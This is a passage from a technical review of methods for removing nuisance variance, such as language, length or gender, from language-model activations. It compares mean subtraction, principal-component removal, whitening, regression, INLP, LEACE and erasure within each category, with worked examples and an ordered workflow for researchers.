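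CONFLICT can also help researchers choose a probe. Normally, a researcher picks the one with the highest AUROC on a separate set of development texts. Choosing the one with the highest CONFLICT score instead reduced the gender sensitivity of the Qwen biography probe from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered its AUROC by 0.001. In the restaurant setting, sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.26 for Gemma, while AUROC fell by 0.012 and 0.005, respectively. Choosing the probe with the lowest LEAK score was less reliable and slightly increased sensitivity to negation. Both methods need nuisance labels for the development texts, and they protect only against the nuisance that the researcher has labelled.

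## Removing nuisance variance, and what each method costs

A researcher who knows of a nuisance can try to remove it before clustering activations or training a probe. The methods range from leaving out a few tokens to rebuilding the dataset, and most can also damage the task category signal. In the worked example from the first section, language is +10 or −10, and the task category is +1 or −1 plus a little noise. An ideal correction would remove language and leave the gap of 2 between arithmetic and history unchanged.

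### Dropping extreme tokens

One rule drops the first position and any special tokens. Another drops token $i$ if its distance from the mean is more than κ times the median distance:

$$\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert>\kappa\cdot\mathrm{median}_j\,\lVert x_j-\mu\rVert$$

Dropping extreme tokens by position is enough for Llama-3.1-8B with its BOS token, but has almost no effect for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose extreme tokens also occur later in the text. Dropping tokens by either rule doesn't remove the effects of language, length or layout on the remaining tokens. For pooled vectors, the extreme tokens must be dropped before averaging, because the average would otherwise include them.

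Anything fitted to the remaining tokens may fail on the dropped ones. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without the tokens that were more than ten times the median distance from the mean. When they tested GPT-2's SAE on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, so outputting the mean every time would have given less error. The model's loss with reconstructed activations was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary SAE. On ordinary tokens, the filter lowered the error outside PC1 only from 13.6% to 13.4% in GPT-2, and raised it from 27.8% to 34.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Failure on the dropped tokens doesn't affect an analysis that feeds nothing back into the model and makes no claims about those tokens.

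### Subtracting a mean

Mean subtraction replaces each activation $x$ with $x-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation over all texts. It can also be done by group, such as by language, replacing $x$ with $x-\mu_g$, where $\mu_g$ is the mean activation over texts in the same group.

In GPT-2 XL, the average activations for different kinds of story share a large component that hides the differences between them. At the 29th of the model's 48 layers, the average over 200 short fantasy stories and similar averages for science fiction and sports stories all decode under the logit lens to the same seven top words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Once the average activation over general text is subtracted, the fantasy vector decodes to words like "Elven" and "enchantment", and the science fiction vector to "interstellar" and "asteroid".

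Subtracting the general average gives a less clear sports vector, with words like "swirling" and "clenched". Subtracting the average over stories of various genres instead gives "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". The general average left in whatever distinguishes stories from other text, so what is removed depends on which texts are averaged.

Subtracting a global mean changes cosine similarities and anything else measured from zero. It does not change the distances between activations or the variance of each coordinate, so k-means and PCA, which already subtracts the mean, give the same results. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean brought cosine similarities between words closer to human similarity ratings in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance.

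Subtracting each group's mean changes the distances between groups. In the example, it removes the language coordinate and leaves the category intact if language and task are unrelated. It fails when the groups differ in content, as in the earlier case, where the English texts were mostly about banks and the French ones mostly about cats. Small groups are also a problem because their means partly reflect chance, so subtracting them removes some of the category's variance too.

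### Removing leading principal components

If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the first $k$ principal components, removing them gives

$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(v_j\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v_j$$

Removing PC1 is appealing because it requires no labels, but without labels nothing ensures that PC1 is nuisance variance. In the example where language and task are unrelated, removing PC1 leaves exactly the category. If all the texts are in English, however, PC1 is the category, and removing it leaves almost nothing.

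The number of components to remove is hard to choose. The all-but-the-top method removes the mean and about one component per hundred dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components from models with 768 dimensions. This generally improved agreement with the human ratings, but agreement remained poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of components gave a significant improvement.

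Removing one principal component is often enough to deal with massive activations. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan removed between 1 and 50 components before training SAEs. With none removed, 4% of the 50 most important features recurred in a second run. Removing one raised this to 86%, and removing more gave between 74% and 90%, with no clear trend. If the result has to go back into the model, PC1 must be added back to it, as in the bypass described earlier.

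### Standardization and whitening

Standardization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation after subtracting the mean:

$$z_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Standardization was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving agreement with human ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. It suits rogue dimensions because they are single coordinates. It also limits massive activations. If 1% of tokens have the same extreme value in a coordinate and the rest are close to zero, the extreme tokens have a standardized value of about 10, whether the original value was 400 or 4,000.

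Standardization works much less well when a nuisance is spread over many coordinates. Suppose we rotate the worked example by 45 degrees, so that both coordinates mix language and task equally. Each coordinate then has a variance of about 50.5, so standardization divides both by the same number, and language still accounts for 99% of the variance.

"Normalization" can also mean rescaling each activation by its own norm. Delisle and Tan tried a version that also subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the SAE's error outside PC1 from 32% to 47%.

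Whitening avoids the dependence on coordinates by rescaling the principal components instead. With $V$ for the matrix of components and $\lambda_i$ for the variance along component $i$, Delisle and Tan used

$$y=\mathrm{diag}\big((\lambda_i+\epsilon)^{-1/2}\big)\,V^T(x-\mu),\qquad \epsilon=10^{-4}\lambda_1$$

With $\epsilon=0$, every direction with any variance would have a variance of 1. PCA could then no longer rank directions by variance, and directions that contain only noise would count as much as those that encode the category. The constant $\epsilon$ limits how much the method enlarges small components.

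In Qwen-2.5-7B, training SAEs on whitened activations reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, from 32.3% to 19.6%, but raised the total error 2.4-fold, from 0.040% to 0.096%. An ordinary SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly because its training loss penalizes errors there so heavily. Whitening reduces this penalty, and about three quarters of the total error then lies along PC1. This does not seem to hurt the model's performance, since its loss with reconstructed activations fell from 2.50 to 2.46 nats. The PC1 bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by almost as much (38%) and also lowered the total error.

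In Qwen-2.5-7B, $\epsilon$ is roughly 300 times the average variance of the other components, so most of them keep their relative sizes and whitening mainly shrinks PC1. This probably explains the similarity to the bypass. In the other models, whitening changed the error outside PC1 only slightly, lowering it in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and raising it in Gemma-2-2B.

### Regressing out measured factors

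Regression can handle several nuisances at once, including numerical ones such as length. Let $f_i$ be the list of measured factors for text $i$. Least squares finds the matrix $B$ that best predicts the activations from the factors, and the correction subtracts the predicted part:

$$x_i'=x_i-B\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

The corrected activations have zero covariance with every factor in the list. If the only factor is group membership, the correction subtracts each group's mean and adds back the overall mean.

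Regression fully removes the effect of a numerical factor only if the factor is entered in the right form. In the earlier example, an extreme first token contributed 1,000 divided by the number of tokens to a text's average activation. If texts of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 tokens are equally common, regressing on length removes only 36% of the resulting variance. Regressing on the logarithm of length removes 77%, and regressing on one divided by length removes all of it. Sorting the texts into narrow length bands and subtracting each band's mean avoids guessing the form.

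A more serious problem arises when the nuisance is correlated with the category. In the worked example, suppose language and task agree in 90% of cases. The covariance between the two coordinates is then 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, and the variance of language is 100, so the slope is 0.08. Regression replaces the category coordinate $c$ with $c-0.08\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the language coordinate:

| Text | Share of texts | Category before | Category after |
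|---|---|---|---|
| English arithmetic | 45% | +1 | +0.2 |
| French history | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |
| French arithmetic | 5% | +1 | +1.8 |
| English history | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |

In the agreeing cases, the gap between arithmetic and history shrinks from 2 to 0.4, but with noise of 0.1, a threshold at zero still classifies 98% of all texts correctly. At 99% agreement, the gap is 0.04 and the threshold classifies only 58% correctly. At 100% agreement, the slope is 0.1 and the gap vanishes. Essentially the same thing happened when Sahoo and colleagues regressed out the source of their reasoning problems.

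Clustering gets worse sooner. At 90% agreement, the best two clusters after regression are the French arithmetic questions and everything else. These match the task labels only 55% of the time, compared with 90% before regression, although the earlier match was due to language.

Regression also makes the category coordinate depend on language. Before the correction, translating an arithmetic question from French to English did not change this coordinate. After it, the same translation lowers the coordinate from 1.8 to 0.2, a drop equal to 80% of the original gap between the tasks. Removing PC1 has almost the same effect, because PC1 tilts towards the category direction when language and category are correlated.

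If the researcher has category labels, the regression can include both category and language, and then subtract only the language part. The slope for language is then zero on the category coordinate, so the full gap between categories remains. This works only if some texts break the usual pairing of language and category. If every arithmetic question is in English and every history question is in French, the two columns of labels are identical, and no calculation on the activations can separate the effect of language from the effect of task. Separating them requires new texts or an assumption from outside the data.

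### Linear erasure

Regression requires the nuisance value of every text it corrects. Erasure methods use labelled texts to fit a single map, which is then applied to all activations, including those from unlabelled texts.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the nuisance and removes the direction the classifier uses. For a nuisance with two values and a classifier with weights $w$, each round computes

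$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

It then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

INLP can remove much more than the nuisance. In the worked example with 90% agreement, a widest-margin classifier uses only the language coordinate, so the first round removes only that coordinate. But the category coordinate still predicts language with 90% accuracy, so the next round removes it too, leaving nothing.

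Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a much less destructive way to reach the same goal. They proved that a linear classifier can't do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same mean. For two groups, it is therefore enough to remove the difference $\delta$ between their means. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma^+$ for its (pseudo)inverse, the formula for two groups is

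$$x'=x-\frac{\delta^T\Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{\delta^T\Sigma^{+}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction estimates how much of the group difference a particular activation contains.

LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing tokens. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues similarly found that one projection along the difference between group means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

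The choice of erasure method affects estimates of how much a model depends on a property. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method. Removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. If they had used only the older method, they would have overestimated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

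LEACE does not solve the problem of correlated factors. In the worked example, the activation reveals language exactly, so LEACE gives the same result as regression, including the shrunken gap of 0.4.

### Erasing within each category

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score averages $a$ on arithmetic and $b$ on history, whatever the language. If 90% of the English texts are arithmetic and 90% of the French texts are history, the score averages $0.9a+0.1b$ over English texts and $0.1a+0.9b$ over French ones, a difference of $0.8(a-b)$. Erasing language over the whole dataset forces this difference to zero, so $a=b$ and the score cannot separate the tasks. Any linear score that still separates them after the erasure must therefore respond to language within at least one task.

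Their alternative removes the language differences within arithmetic and within history, but not the overall difference that comes from the correlation. In the example, both within-task differences lie along the language coordinate, so this removes language and keeps the full gap of 2. Klein's erased probes used the same idea, which may be why erasure made them less sensitive to the nuisance.

The table shows how well 2-means clusters match the task in the worked example after each correction:

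| Correction | Language and task unrelated | Agree in 90% of cases | Always agree | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or global mean subtracted | 50% | 90% | 100% | about 100% |
| PC1 removed | about 100% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Language means subtracted, regression or LEACE | about 100% | 55% | 50% | about 100% |
| Language erased within each task | about 100% | about 100% | impossible | about 100% |

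He and colleagues tested their method on image-model activations from 19,237 chest X-rays. The category was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and in 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasing within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. A small neural network performed almost as well after either method, so erasure mainly hurt linear probes, which most studies of language models use.

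Subtracting the overall mean difference between images with and without a tube made the tube easier for a small network to detect among images with the same diagnosis. The AUROC rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the image model. As in the regression example, the subtraction had added information about the tube to other parts of the activations.

Erasing within categories requires labels for both factors and enough examples of every combination. In the X-ray data, the researchers had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. When they repeated the experiment on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the method clearly beat LEACE only for strongly correlated pairs.

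A similar problem arose in text when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on biographies. The accuracy of an occupation classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised this gap again to 0.158. This is consistent with gender remaining readable among people with the same occupation, which Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted could happen with INLP.

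### Nonlinear traces and unnamed nuisances

Linear erasure makes the group means equal, but groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose English texts are at +3 and −3 equally often on some coordinate, and French texts are at 0. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight. A small network that computes the absolute value can still identify the language every time.

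Real activations contain many such traces. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender bias fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In He and colleagues' experiment with faces, small networks recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90.

The linear guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On those data, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, it reached 0.54 to 0.55 because the estimated means were slightly off. This error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, so it is likely to be larger in a study with 2,000 texts and 3,584 dimensions.

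Some methods also try to remove nonlinear traces. One maps activations into a much larger space of nonlinear functions and applies linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this only stops classifiers that are linear in the larger space. Their method trains a series of networks, each reducing a general measure of statistical dependence on the nuisance while trying to preserve other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found that the erased property became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for information about the category.

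Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that a nuisance can be erased completely without losing anything else if it is independent of everything else in the activation. They acknowledge that if it is entangled with other information, no method can fully erase the nuisance and fully preserve that information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a nuisance from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

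These methods remove only what the researcher has labelled. LEACE removes one direction for a nuisance with two values, so erasing language can change the covariance between text length and the activations only along that direction. If length also affects the activations in other directions, a probe can pass every test for language and still sort by length. Klein lists the same limitation for nuisance tests, which don't measure a probe's sensitivity to nuisances that nobody examined. Whitening or removing leading components can reduce an unlabelled nuisance, but only if it accounts for much of the variance, and they also reduce any category that does.

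### Balancing and pairing the data

The problems with correlated factors disappear if the dataset contains equal numbers of every combination of factors. In the worked example, the regression slope is then zero, and regression, LEACE and subtracting each language's mean all keep the full category gap.

Balancing an existing dataset costs data. With 2,000 texts and 90% agreement, there are only 100 French arithmetic questions and 100 English history questions, so a balanced sample has 400 texts. Weighting keeps all the texts but counts those with task $t$ and nuisance value $n$ in proportion to

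$$w(t,n)=\frac{P(t)\,P(n)}{P(t,n)}$$

The exceptions then get a weight of 5 and the other texts a weight of 0.56. Because a few texts count so heavily, averages are about as precise as with 720 equally weighted texts. If a combination is missing, its weight would be infinite, so the researcher has to collect or write new texts.

Balancing alone does not reduce the nuisance variance, so 2-means still separates English from French. But it allows a later correction to remove the variance from language without removing the differences between categories.

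Pairing goes further by matching individual texts. If texts $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ in category but share a language, length and layout, the difference

$$d_i=x(a_i)-x(b_i)$$

cancels whatever those shared properties add to both activations. An English arithmetic question minus an English history question is 0 on the language coordinate and about 2 on the category coordinate. This holds even if most of the pairs are in English. It does not cancel effects that depend on the combination of category and nuisance, like the combined coordinate in the "Banana" and "Shed" example.

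Writing matched texts can also make the writer's style a nuisance, as in Devbunova's crossed design. Using several writers, or having one writer rewrite the texts of every category, reduces this risk. Even balanced data may leave some sensitivity to the nuisance if the model's directions for category and nuisance overlap, as Klein found with opinions about food and service.

### An order of work

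Balancing has to come before most corrections, and measuring has to come before both. A sensible order is:

1. **Inspect norms.** Plot the norm of every token at the chosen layer, and check whether the software adds a BOS token. If a few tokens stand far apart, drop them before pooling and recompute PC1.
2. **Measure the variance shares of known factors.** Include at least language, length, source and template, and use separate texts for fitting and scoring. Count the texts in every combination of category and nuisance, because a missing combination rules out any later separation of the two.
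3. **Balance the data.** Collect texts for the missing combinations, match lengths, and pool over the same range of positions in every text.
4. **Correct.** Start with the mildest method that targets the factor, such as subtracting its group means, and fit it on one part of the data and apply it to another. Then check whether a small nonlinear network can still predict the nuisance within each category. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from any edit of that size.
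5. **Retest on new sources.** Use datasets that played no part in fitting the correction or the probe, with each category in more than one of them. New texts from the old sources would share the same unnamed nuisances, so a probe that relies on them would pass again.
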